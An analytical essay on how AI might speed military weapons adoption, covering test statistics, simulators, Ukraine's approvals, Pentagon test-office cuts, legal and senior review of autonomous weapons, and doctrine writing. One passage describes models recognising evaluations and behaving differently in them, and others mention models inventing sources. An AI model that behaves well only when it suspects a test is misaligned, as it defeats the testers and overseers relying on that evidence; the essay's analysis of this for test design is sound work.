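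Under the 30-day rule for new AI models, testers would get about 86 flights before the next model arrived. Even if all 86 went well, the software might strike the wrong target as often as once in 29 flights. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in that time, testers would need 700 flights a week. They could reuse evidence from the old model if both models failed in the same ways, but a retrained neural network can lose skills its predecessor had.

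A single failure would lengthen the test to about 4,700 flights, or 237 weeks, with no second failure allowed. Even software that is twice as good as the standard, failing on average once in 2,000 flights, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 flights without a failure.

Few weapons get thousands of trials. The Precision Strike Missile went into production after 11 flight tests, and even 11 perfect flights would rule out only failure rates above about 24% with 95% confidence. Officials can accept so few tests because engineers understand why a rocket motor works and can test its parts separately. Engineers know much less about why a neural network mistakes a tractor for a tank, so officials have to rely more on results from many trials. Those results are useful only if the trials resemble real missions. For example, 3,000 flights over one dry valley would reveal little about how a system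 performs in snow.

### Fire Scout and THAAD

Formal operational testing can take up a small part of the time between an aircraft's first flight and its clearance for operations. The MQ-8C Fire Scout helicopter first flew in 2013. The Navy declared it ready for operations on 28 June 2019 (Jennings, *US Navy declares IOC for MQ-8C Fire Scout*). Its operational test ran only from April 2018 to March 2019, according to DOT&E, so it took about one of those six years. Development and developmental testing took up most of the rest. An AI that halved the length of the operational test would have saved around six months.

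The THAAD missile defence system took 16 years to get from its 1992 contract to its first unit in 2008, and 13 of those years came after testing began. Much of that testing was design work, because engineers had to find the cause of a failure, change the missile and fly again. Problems continued after fielding, and Steckler notes failed tests after software upgrades as late as 2020.

AI can save time by shortening each round of testing or reducing the number of rounds. Suppose a missile needs six rounds of eight months each, or 48 months in total. If AI cuts two months of analysis from each round, the total falls to 36 months. If AI instead finds enough faults before the first launch to halve the number of rounds, the total falls to 24 months. Doing both reduces it to 18 months.

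### Designing trials and analysing them

AI can shorten analysis because much of it is desk work. It could match radar tracks with cockpit video, flag odd readings and draft the report overnight. That would have helped with the T-7A trainer's backlog of test results. AI can also write test plans, but the larger gain would come from choosing better trials.

Suppose that guidance software fails only when snow and smoke occur together, which happens on one mission in 50. If it fails on 5% of those missions, testers flying in randomly chosen conditions would see a failure about once in 1,000 flights. An AI that searched simulations for weak spots might point them to snow and smoke, where they would see a failure about once in 20 flights. After about 60 clean flights in those conditions, they could conclude that the failure rate there was below 5%, which would take three weeks instead of 150.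 The saving depends on failures being negligible everywhere else. If the AI missed another weak spot, the 60 flights wouldn't reveal it.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, shows how quickly engineers can change and fly AI software once they have a suitable test aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base says the X-62A team went from installing AI agents to the first dogfight between an AI and a human pilot in less than a year. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that four companies' AI agents flew the aircraft in 17 hours of testing in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that engineers switched between algorithms in minutes, and that pilots sometimes completed tests for two research programmes within hours of each other.

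A later campaign added an infrared sensor that feeds target information to the AI. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights and a three-month timeline for developing the recent tests.

These speeds are impressive for research, but they don't show how long it would take to clear an AI pilot for squadrons. Even if all 27 intercepts had gone perfectly, they would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. And if the software kept changing between flights, the early flights tested a different program from the later ones. The X-62A is better evidence that AI can speed up the cycle of flying, learning and fixing than that it can speed up proving an AI pilot is ready for squadrons. The work also went quickly largely because engineers had rebuilt the aircraft for the purpose, and most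 programmes don't have an aircraft like that.

### When a simulated trial counts

A computer can simulate 3,000 trials overnight, but simulated flights are evidence about the real weapon only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the real world. Engineers therefore verify the simulator (check that the program does what they intended), validate it (compare its results with real ones), and ask an official to accredit it for a particular use. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI, 2022) describes researchers making this comparison for the F-35 using data from flight tests and simulation.

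Ideally the comparison uses real flights that the builders didn't use to tune the simulator. It covers only the conditions of those flights. If the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that blinds the drone's camera on one flight in 200, a million clean simulated flights won't reveal the problem. To show by counting alone that such omissions cause fewer than one failure in 1,000 flights, testers would need the 3,000 real flights again. Simulation saves the most time where engineers already understand the physics, as with an aircraft's response to its controls, and less where they don't, as with a neural network processing images taken through smoke.

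The largest recent case is the Joint Simulation Environment, a virtual battlefield in Maryland where pilots flew simulated F-35s. Its builders had to reproduce modern enemy air defences that the Pentagon's outdoor ranges don't have, so in this respect the simulated trials were more realistic than live ones. DOT&E lists 64 simulated trials: 11 in defence against enemy aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 in combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

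Officials accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023, while 65 known deficiencies remained. DOT&E reviewed the testers' planned workarounds and judged the trials adequate. The testers finished on 21 September, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023). The 64 trials therefore took three weeks or less.

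Getting the simulator ready took far longer. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* gives the simulator's original due date as 2017. After the last outdoor trial ended in June 2021, the programme waited more than two years for a simulator that was supposed to be ready before operational testing began. Breaking Defense attributes the delays to technical problems and the pandemic. An AI that ran the 64 trials instantly would have saved three weeks at most, but one that helped to build and check the simulator might have saved years. A second simulator for a similar aircraft should also be quicker to build, though the F-35's upgrades already require new models of weapons and threats.

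The wait delayed formal approval for full-rate production from the end of 2019 to March 2024, the month after DOT&E issued its classified assessment. But it did little to delay deliveries of F-35s to squadrons, because the Pentagon had kept buying them throughout, and manufacturers had built more than 900 by September 2023. Overlapping production with testing meant that deliveries didn't have to wait for the tests to finish, but it also led to some 14 versions of the aircraft and the risk of expensive retrofits.

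### Two weeks in Ukraine

Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. That is a speed-up of 26 to 52 times, but the two figures measure different procedures. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* explains that before 2022 a new weapon went through factory tests, state trials before a military commission, entry into a NATO-style catalogue and then approval for use. Since the invasion, a new system has needed only the approval for use. That approval is valid only in wartime, and officials expect every system to go through the full procedure once the fighting stops.

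The government then shortened the remaining paperwork, limiting it to 20 days from November 2023 and 10 days from May 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Only five documents*. Manufacturers usually run the tests and submit the report themselves. A later reform let the military buy tactical drones with only the manufacturer's own quality certificate, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. CSIS finds that approval for other kinds of equipment can still take three months in practice.

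CSIS credits the speed to these changes in the rules, and AI could have done little to bring it about while the state trials were compulsory. Much of the testing now happens at the front, which also makes it easier to get enough test flights. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so if 1% of them carried new guidance software, it would be tested on 3,000 flights in just over a month, compared with nearly three years on the range. Somebody would have to record how each flight ended, which is hard when a drone has lost its link, and the failures would happen among soldiers and civilians instead of on an empty range.

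Steckler thinks the right amount of testing depends on the weapon, from quick field trials for an expendable drone to years for an advanced fighter. A speed-up factor from Ukraine's drones therefore shouldn't be used in an estimate for an aircraft or an air defence system.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The United States has also cut back on testing, but by shrinking the office that oversees it. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. The armed services run the trials, while DOT&E oversees them, approves test plans for the programmes on its list and reports the results. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of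 Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). The Government Accountability Office gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said the office's redundant work was slowing weapons deliveries.

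GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had merged or ended, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they each covered more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that units were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office has since recovered a little, and the authorised civilian posts in GAO's table total 45 for January 2026.

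Congress responded in the defence act for 2026 by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon wasn't meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They added that only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts were on the oversight list in February, and asked how the office would measure its own performance, including on staff duties that automation and AI may supplement. By then the office had removed all its public annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also describes the removal.

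The cuts could shorten the testing stage if fewer overseers ask for fewer trials, or lengthen it if plans have to wait for an overworked official. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but it doesn't report how long tests now take. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. If test times fall after 2025, researchers will have to work out whether AI sped up the work or the Pentagon did less of it. The missing annual reports would have helped, since they gave the dates, trial counts and deficiencies for weapons such as the F-35 and Fire Scout.

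### Why a more capable system may take longer to test

Better AI should fail less often, so it should need fewer rounds of fixes and retesting. But the more reliable a system has to be, the longer it takes to prove that it is. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Commanders may well demand the stricter standard before they let a weapon choose its own targets.

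More capable systems also take longer to test because they do more things. Suppose testers want to rule out failure rates above 1% in each of five conditions, such as night, smoke and jamming. Software that only recognises vehicles needs 1,500 trials without a failure, or 75 weeks at 20 a week. An AI with ten functions, including recognising vehicles, planning routes, picking weapons and coordinating other drones, needs 15,000 trials, which would take more than 14 years. Nobody would run that test, so officials would probably permit only a few functions, or add a simple program that blocks any strike outside an agreed area and test that program thoroughly. Either choice would shorten testing but limit what the AI can do.

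A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers have seen language models write, in the reasoning they produce before answering, that a scenario looks like an evaluation. Much simpler software can be designed to detect tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. A trained model could develop this behaviour without anyone planning it, because training can reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests. The model may learn the signs of a test, such as unusually tidy scenarios or an enemy that never does anything strange.

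If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, 3,000 trials without a failure limit its failure rate only in situations it takes for tests. Simulations promise the most trials but are probably the easiest to recognise, so the problem would be worst there. Testers could hide test cases among routine tasks, or have the model make recommendations during real missions without acting on them and compare its choices with the crew's. Both methods can produce results only as fast as real operations take place. The concern applies mainly to general-purpose models that reason about their situation, and hardly at all to a $300 guidance module that only tracks vehicles.

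### The two years of testing, with AI

The table shows one way the ten-year programme's 24 months of testing might divide up. All its figures are assumptions. In the cautious case, AI speeds up only planning, analysis and fixing. In the ambitious case, it speeds these up much more, and half the trials move into a simulator that officials have already accredited, which halves the time spent on trials and on waiting for ranges.

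| Step | Today (months) | Cautious (months) | Ambitious (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the trials | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for ranges, equipment and crews | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Running the trials | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Analysis and reports | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixing faults and retesting | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 20 | 9 |

Testing then goes 1.2 to 2.7 times faster. If the weapon's AI has so many functions that the trials take twice as long to run, the cautious total rises to 28 months, four more than today, and the ambitious total to 13. The estimate for a weapon that needs a new simulator should be near the cautious end, given how long the F-35's simulator took.

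Even with instant planning, analysis and repairs, the ambitious case needs seven months for waiting and running trials, so around half a year is a reasonable minimum for complex hardware in peacetime. The minimum is a couple of weeks for a cheap drone whose users accept failures in combat.

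## Legal review and senior approval

A weapon that passes its trials still needs approval, for which the hypothetical ten-year programme allows six months. Lawyers do part of that work, and if the weapon chooses its own targets, some of the Pentagon's most senior officials may also have to agree.

### What lawyers ask about a new weapon

A weapons review checks whether an armed force can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol to carry out these reviews. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no procedure or deadline, and states don't have to publish their findings.

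The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 doesn't bind the country. US policy has still required legal reviews since the 1970s. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon (one bans lasers designed to blind people, for example), whether the weapon would cause suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning its users can't direct it at a lawful target. They judge a weapon by its intended use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it.

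Lawyers can answer these questions about a rifle from its specifications and a few tests of its ammunition. The questions are much harder to answer when software picks the targets, because whether users can direct the weapon lawfully depends on how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Only testers can measure that error rate, so legal review depends more on testing when a weapon uses AI.

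### The weapons that need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, adds a senior review for some autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban them, contrary to some news reports. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

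By these definitions, the Ukrainian drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres is semi-autonomous, because the pilot has already chosen the tank. An American version wouldn't need the senior review. But if the pilot sent it into a valley to hit any tank of a certain model, it would need the review, because under the directive a model of tank isn't a specific group of targets.

Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. A gun that shoots down drones attacking a base is exempt if an operator supervises it and can stop it. So are supervised weapons that defend vehicles and ships, as long as they target equipment rather than people. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, are exempt even without supervision.

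Any other autonomous weapon that the directive covers needs approval twice, unless an earlier approval already extends to it. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before the first decision and a full review before the second.

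Engineers can build prototypes before the first approval, because formal development starts only once the technology has matured. But a faster purchasing route doesn't avoid the second approval, because the directive treats any operational use of a system, even a prototype, as fielding.

Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The armed services still have to carry out their legal reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the defence act for 2026 requires DoD to tell Congress about any waiver.

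The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how DoD intends to use them. An office in a hurry could field a drone in a mode where pilots choose every target, then seek approval for an autonomous mode later. Units would get the drone sooner, but the autonomous mode would have its own adoption lag, which an analyst who counted only the drone's arrival would miss. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse the categories and that DoD should tighten its definitions.

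### The update Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave DoD 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. DoD doesn't appear to have published an update by early November, so the 2023 rules are still the best basis for an estimate.

DoD might have changed Directive 3000.09 quietly. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that DoD revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. However, the law requires DoD to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so a revision would be hard to keep secret for long.

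It is unclear from the memorandum whether the new rules will be looser. Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, but he also calls for rigorous testing and an unbroken chain of command. He gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those could shorten legal reviews, since lawyers wouldn't have to work out what each programme had measured. Yearly reviews of the directive could have the opposite effect, because a programme that spends six years between its first and second approvals might have to satisfy several versions of the rules.

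Some proposals would also extend the senior review to more systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that AI software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive currently excludes systems that aren't weapons, no matter how much they influence who gets hit. If DoD accepted CSIS's argument, some targeting software could need two rounds of senior approval, which would lengthen the adoption lag for one of the kinds of system where AI could otherwise shorten it most.

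Congress may limit how far DoD can loosen the rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the existing review process into law, whereas the House committee's version would tell the Pentagon to update the directive and leave the department more discretion. This affects speed because the department's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board might be able to set the senior review aside today, but not if the Senate text became law. Liang thinks the bill's path through Congress is uncertain.

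### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

Published figures for how long a weapons review takes are scarce, and the most useful one is a target. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days from when reviewers receive the required information, while The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* gives the target as "generally within 10 days". The figure comes from the September version of the memo. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that DoD issued a corrected copy in November.

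The 10-day target suggests that DoD considers the legal work itself fairly short, at least for a familiar kind of weapon. But nobody has shown that reviewers meet the target, and the 10 days don't start until they have the information. A review could officially take 10 days even if lawyers had first waited five months for a test report.

Most of the memo's other measures shorten waits without needing AI. The services are to share completed legal reviews, and officials who reject a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation. If an approval authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester has to notify Hegseth's office.

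Better figures may exist but not be public. The defence act for 2025 requires DoD to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. If those reports give the date of each request and each decision, congressional staff could measure how long the senior review takes.

### Which parts AI could shorten

Armed forces publish little about how they conduct weapons reviews, let alone about using AI in them, so an estimate of how much time AI could save has to start from the steps in a review. Someone collects the test results and technical documents, a lawyer drafts an analysis, and other offices comment on it. Senior officials then read the file, ask questions and decide, and the last signature may have to wait until an official is free.

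The table divides the ten-year programme's six months among these steps, for a weapon that needs senior approval. The figures are in weeks, and all are assumptions. In the cautious case, AI helps with documents. In the ambitious case, it also answers most of the other offices' questions as they arise, and officials decide faster because the file is clearer.

| Step | Today | Cautious | Ambitious |
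|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering test data and documents | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Drafting | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Consulting other offices | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Reading, questions and decision | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Waiting for signatures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 20 | 10.5 |

Approval is then 1.3 to 2.5 times faster. Even if gathering and drafting were instant, the ambitious case would take nine weeks, so about two months is a reasonable minimum in peacetime under current rules. In an emergency, a waiver and a 10-day legal review could cut that to two or three weeks.

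Officials are already turning to software for one kind of approval. In his memo, Hegseth backs Project Spectrum Strike, which uses AI to coordinate and authorise the use of radio frequencies across the US government. Software suits this task because engineers can calculate whether two transmitters will interfere with each other. Success with frequencies wouldn't show that AI could decide weapons reviews, because it takes judgement to decide whether a weapon's users can adequately tell soldiers from civilians.

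AI could also help determine whether a weapon needs the senior review at all. DoD's 2023 revision of the directive added a one-page flowchart for this and a working group that advises programmes. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the changes made a vague process clearer. An AI tool could take a programme through the flowchart in minutes and flag doubtful answers for the working group.

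One serious objection to using AI for the legal analysis is that language models can invent sources. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a reviewer can catch an invented treaty article by looking it up. Omissions are harder to catch. If an AI summarises 400 test reports and leaves out the one in which the drone attacked an ambulance, the summary will still read well, and the reviewer would have to go back to the reports to find the gap. A second AI could search the reports for anything that contradicts the draft, though it might miss the same things.

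Confidentiality limits which AI tools lawyers can use. A review file describes a weapon's weaknesses, so it can't go into a public chatbot. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, DoD's September instruction limits developers to approved AI tools and requires software teams to record which models and versions they used. Lawyers would need a similar record to find the affected reviews if a model later turned out to be unreliable.

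Officials can't hand responsibility to an AI tool either. The directive names the officials who must verify that each condition holds, and only government employees and service members can sit on the working group that supports them. An official who signs an AI's summary without reading it has met the formal requirement but exercised no judgement, so a review must take at least as long as the reading does. If each file takes a senior official one day, five reviews a year are easy, but 200 would take up most of a working year. The number may well grow, since the April targeting doctrine suggests that US forces may need "completely autonomous systems". However, DoD told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

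### Repeating the review when the AI changes

The directive requires an approved weapon to go through senior review again, both before formal development and before fielding, if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every month and each counts as a substantial change. Even if the process took only the table's ambitious total of 10.5 weeks, two more models would arrive before officials had decided on the first.

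The rules can also conflict. Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogramme the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a fix for a new enemy trick may itself need another review, and in Ukraine each side often finds such tricks in less than a week.

Officials could reduce the problem by approving a range of future versions instead of a single one. They might allow any update that keeps the weapon to the same kinds of vehicle and terrain, with an error rate below a stated limit. Testers would then only have to show that each new version stayed within the range, and AI could do much of that comparison. This seems compatible with the present directive, which requires a new review only when a change goes beyond the earlier approval. It would be hard to decide how wide to make the range, since a very wide one would amount to approving weapons that nobody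 had examined.

### A small share of a long programme

For large weapons, legal review probably takes up a small share of the lag and mostly waits for test evidence, so speeding it up would make little difference. Approval takes six months of the ten-year programme, or 5%, so abolishing it would make the programme only about 1.05 times as fast. The ambitious AI tools would save less than four months.

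Approval takes up a larger share of the total time as other stages shrink. With the ambitious estimates for design, production and testing, and six months for doctrine, training and acceptance, the programme would last about 47 months, and an unchanged approval stage would take up 13% of that. For new targeting software on drones that units already own, coding and testing might take two months. Six months of approval would then be three-quarters of the time to fielding, so faster coding would hardly speed up fielding.

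The claim about test evidence is also mostly right, but reviewers wait for more than tests. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that crews have shown they can use it with appropriate judgement, and that adequate training and doctrine are available. The ten-year programme assumed that this work begins after approval, but for an autonomous weapon much of it has to come first. A programme that finishes its trials without manuals or trained crews will have to wait for them, however quickly its lawyers work.

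## Doctrine and organisation

Senior officials have to check that doctrine exists before they approve an autonomous weapon, and AI could help a programme meet that condition by drafting a manual in an afternoon. Commanders must still accept the doctrine, the force must reorganise its units and jobs to suit it, and units must practise it until it works. Faster drafting therefore shortens the adoption lag only to the extent that drafting was causing the delay.

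### Two years for one manual

The US Army fully revised Field Manual 3-0, its main manual on how it fights, in 2021 and 2022. *Retired GOs help shape tomorrow’s Army doctrine* (Stenson, 2021) gives the schedule. In May 2021 six retired generals spent a week criticising a complete draft at what the staff called a "murder board". The writers then had several weeks to revise it before the whole Army began commenting on it in July. A second round of comments was to follow in early 2022, with publication on 14 June. The Army published the manual in October 2022.

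Rich Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, said that authors may work on an idea for six or eight months before outsiders misread it. The table therefore assumes eight months of drafting before the murder board. Its other figures, also in months, follow the planned dates.

| Step | As planned | Instant drafting | Instant drafting, one round of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
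| Drafting | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Murder board and rewriting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First round of comments | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Second round, approval and publication | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 13 | 9.5 |

Instant drafting would make the revision 1.6 times as fast, and halving the drafting time would make it 1.2 times as fast. Dropping a round of comments would save another three and a half months and would not require AI.

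The Joint Staff, which produces doctrine for all the services together, has already made a similar cut. Katsos (2021), in *U.S. Joint Doctrine Development and Influence on NATO*, reports that it shortened its reviews by 8 to 10 months, partly by circulating a single draft and no longer requiring lower-level staff to comment. A routine revision now takes 12.5 months. If the total time fell by the full 8 to 10 months, revisions are 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as before, about the same speedup that instant drafting would give Field Manual 3-0.

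A manual for one new weapon concerns fewer people and should take less time to produce, though manuals on narrower subjects can be slow too. The Army spent three years developing its 2010 manual on planning, according to Roosevelt's *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity*.

### What the doctrine writers use AI for

Creed's writers already use AI, though the changes described in Stenson's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026) are small so far. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a task that could once take a new author days. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer, gave another tool some early thoughts, got three paragraphs back and kept one sentence. He told Task & Purpose (*Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*) that he also gives a model 10 to 30 field reports at a time and asks what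 they have in common.

The writers have caught the tools inventing sources, such as a 1994 journal article by a Colonel Jones. AI also based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual, an error caught only because the person creating the test knew the subject. Creed insists that people check every line. McMahan says he works much faster with AI, but this is his impression, and he gives no figure for the time saved on a whole manual. AI might eventually save more time by sorting reviewers' comments and finding contradictions between manuals, because that work falls in the longer part of the schedule.

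Drone doctrine has a different problem because its writers don't yet know what it should say. In April 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) ordered the Army to put unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026. Eleven months later the Army was still finalising its manual on using small drones. "As operational forces gain expertise, we can better determine what the doctrine should say," Creed said in the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026). Fielding the drones first means that units don't have to wait for the manual, but troops still need time to learn from using them.

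### Tanks, AirLand Battle and counterinsurgency

Tanks first fought in September 1916, and Germany formed its first panzer divisions, which put tanks, motorised infantry and artillery under one commander, in October 1935. The time spent writing doctrine explains little of this 19-year gap. The German army published a manual on combining its different arms in 1921, when the Treaty of Versailles forbade it to own tanks, and a better one in 1933. Most of the delay came from the treaty, immature tanks and radios, and disputes over who should command the tanks. Britain tested an experimental mechanised force in 1927, disbanded it, and formed its first armoured division in 1937. France, which lost to Germany in 1940, had more tanks but assigned many of them to support infantry.

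The US Army took six years to replace one doctrine for fighting the Soviet Union with another. General William DePuy's 1976 manual concentrated on defending with massed firepower. Critics thought it too passive, and field commanders worried about the Soviet forces that would arrive behind the first attackers. His successor, General Donn Starry, spent years refining and promoting an alternative. The 1982 edition, which set out "AirLand Battle", told commanders to seize the initiative and strike deep behind the front. A few officers at Fort Leavenworth wrote it in roughly the last two of the six years. Starry's *To Change an Army* (1983) lists building a consensus among the requirements for change. After 1982, the Army still needed new divisions and years of mock battles in the Californian desert before it fought this way in the Gulf in 1991.

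Counterinsurgency doctrine came faster because soldiers were dying for lack of it. Iraqi insurgents were attacking American troops by the summer of 2003, and the Army published its new manual in December 2006. General David Petraeus took over at Fort Leavenworth in October 2005, and his team had a draft ready for outside criticism by February 2006. If AI had written that draft in a day, it might have cut three months from a delay of about three and a half years. An interim manual had already come out in October 2004, and Colonel H.R. McMaster's regiment used similar methods in the city of Tal Afar in 2005. The services' joint manuals were slower still. Katsos finds that the Joint Staff took four to seven years after the September 2001 attacks to reissue its most important ones, and he blames this mainly on waiting for policy from above.

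### Do promotions or politicians change armies?

Two political scientists offer rival explanations for such delays. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argues that peacetime innovation happens when respected senior officers back a new way of fighting and create a career path for the young officers who practise it. The change takes hold as those officers reach high rank. American naval aviation is one of his examples. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a battleship officer, took charge of the Navy's new aviation bureau in 1921, and a 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators. Carriers replaced battleships at the centre of the fleet in 1942, some 21 years after Moffett started.

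Barry Posen argues in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces rarely change much on their own. Civilian leaders force change when a foreign threat frightens them, often with advice from officers who disagree with their own service. His evidence includes British air defence in the late 1930s, when ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to buy fighters instead of more bombers. Rosen replies that the air force had been working on air defence since the First World War, so ministers at most sped up work that officers already had well under way.

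If Rosen is right, the slowest part of a large change is waiting for officers to be promoted, and AI can do little about that. An American lieutenant needs about 25 years to become a general, and AI doesn't shorten that unless the services also rewrite their promotion rules. If Posen is right, the delay lasts until politicians become alarmed, which could happen quickly if a rival's AI improved suddenly. AI might also give ministers their own analysis of military questions, so that they depended less on the officers who resisted them, though this could speed up bad changes just as easily as good ones.

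Their disagreement matters most when a change threatens careers. Replacing helicopter squadrons with drone units may require both a new generation of generals and pressure from a frightened minister, while a tool that helps a planning staff write orders requires neither. In war, change can also come from below. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainians at first resisted small explosive drones, and later ones guided by fibre-optic cable, because they seemed crude, but demand from front-line units prevailed.

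### Practising on a computer

Peacetime armies can gain some of the experience they lack from war games. In Rosen's naval case, games at the Naval War College helped officers see the value of launching many aircraft at once, years before the Navy had the carriers to do it. AI could let designers set up a game in an hour and play it thousands of times.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes two such projects in DoD's January 2026 strategy. Swarm Forge is a competition to discover and test tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms, and Agent Network develops AI agents to help plan campaigns. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also planned to open a "GenWar" laboratory in 2026, where players could direct a detailed combat simulation in ordinary language. None of these projects has yet produced a public figure usable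 as a speed-up factor.

AI planning tools have had serious weaknesses. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, an AI system for military planning, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. A planner who can't work out distances and travel times will propose attacks that no unit could carry out. Newer models may well have fewer of these weaknesses, and connecting a model to a proper simulation would help.

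Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a US–China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in the specific actions they chose. The models are now old, but the experiment shows why a thousand games between copies of one model may be worth much less than a thousand games between different people. Games are therefore more useful for choosing which ideas to test in field trials than for replacing those trials.

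### Apaches and Shadows

The US Army spent 11 years on pairing Apache attack helicopters with drones, an idea that needed no new aircraft, according to Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons involved. The commander of a task force that paired them in Iraq in 2006 said that missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% for aircraft working alone. From 2014 the Army put Apaches and Shadow drones under one command. The Shadow was already in service, and an Apache pilot could take control of it in flight.

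The Army mainly wanted to fill the gap left by its retiring scout helicopters, so it used Shadow drones as extra eyes for helicopter pilots. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could. Apache crews were too busy to deal with a drone link that often needed attention. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units had valued the drone as a scout, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed.

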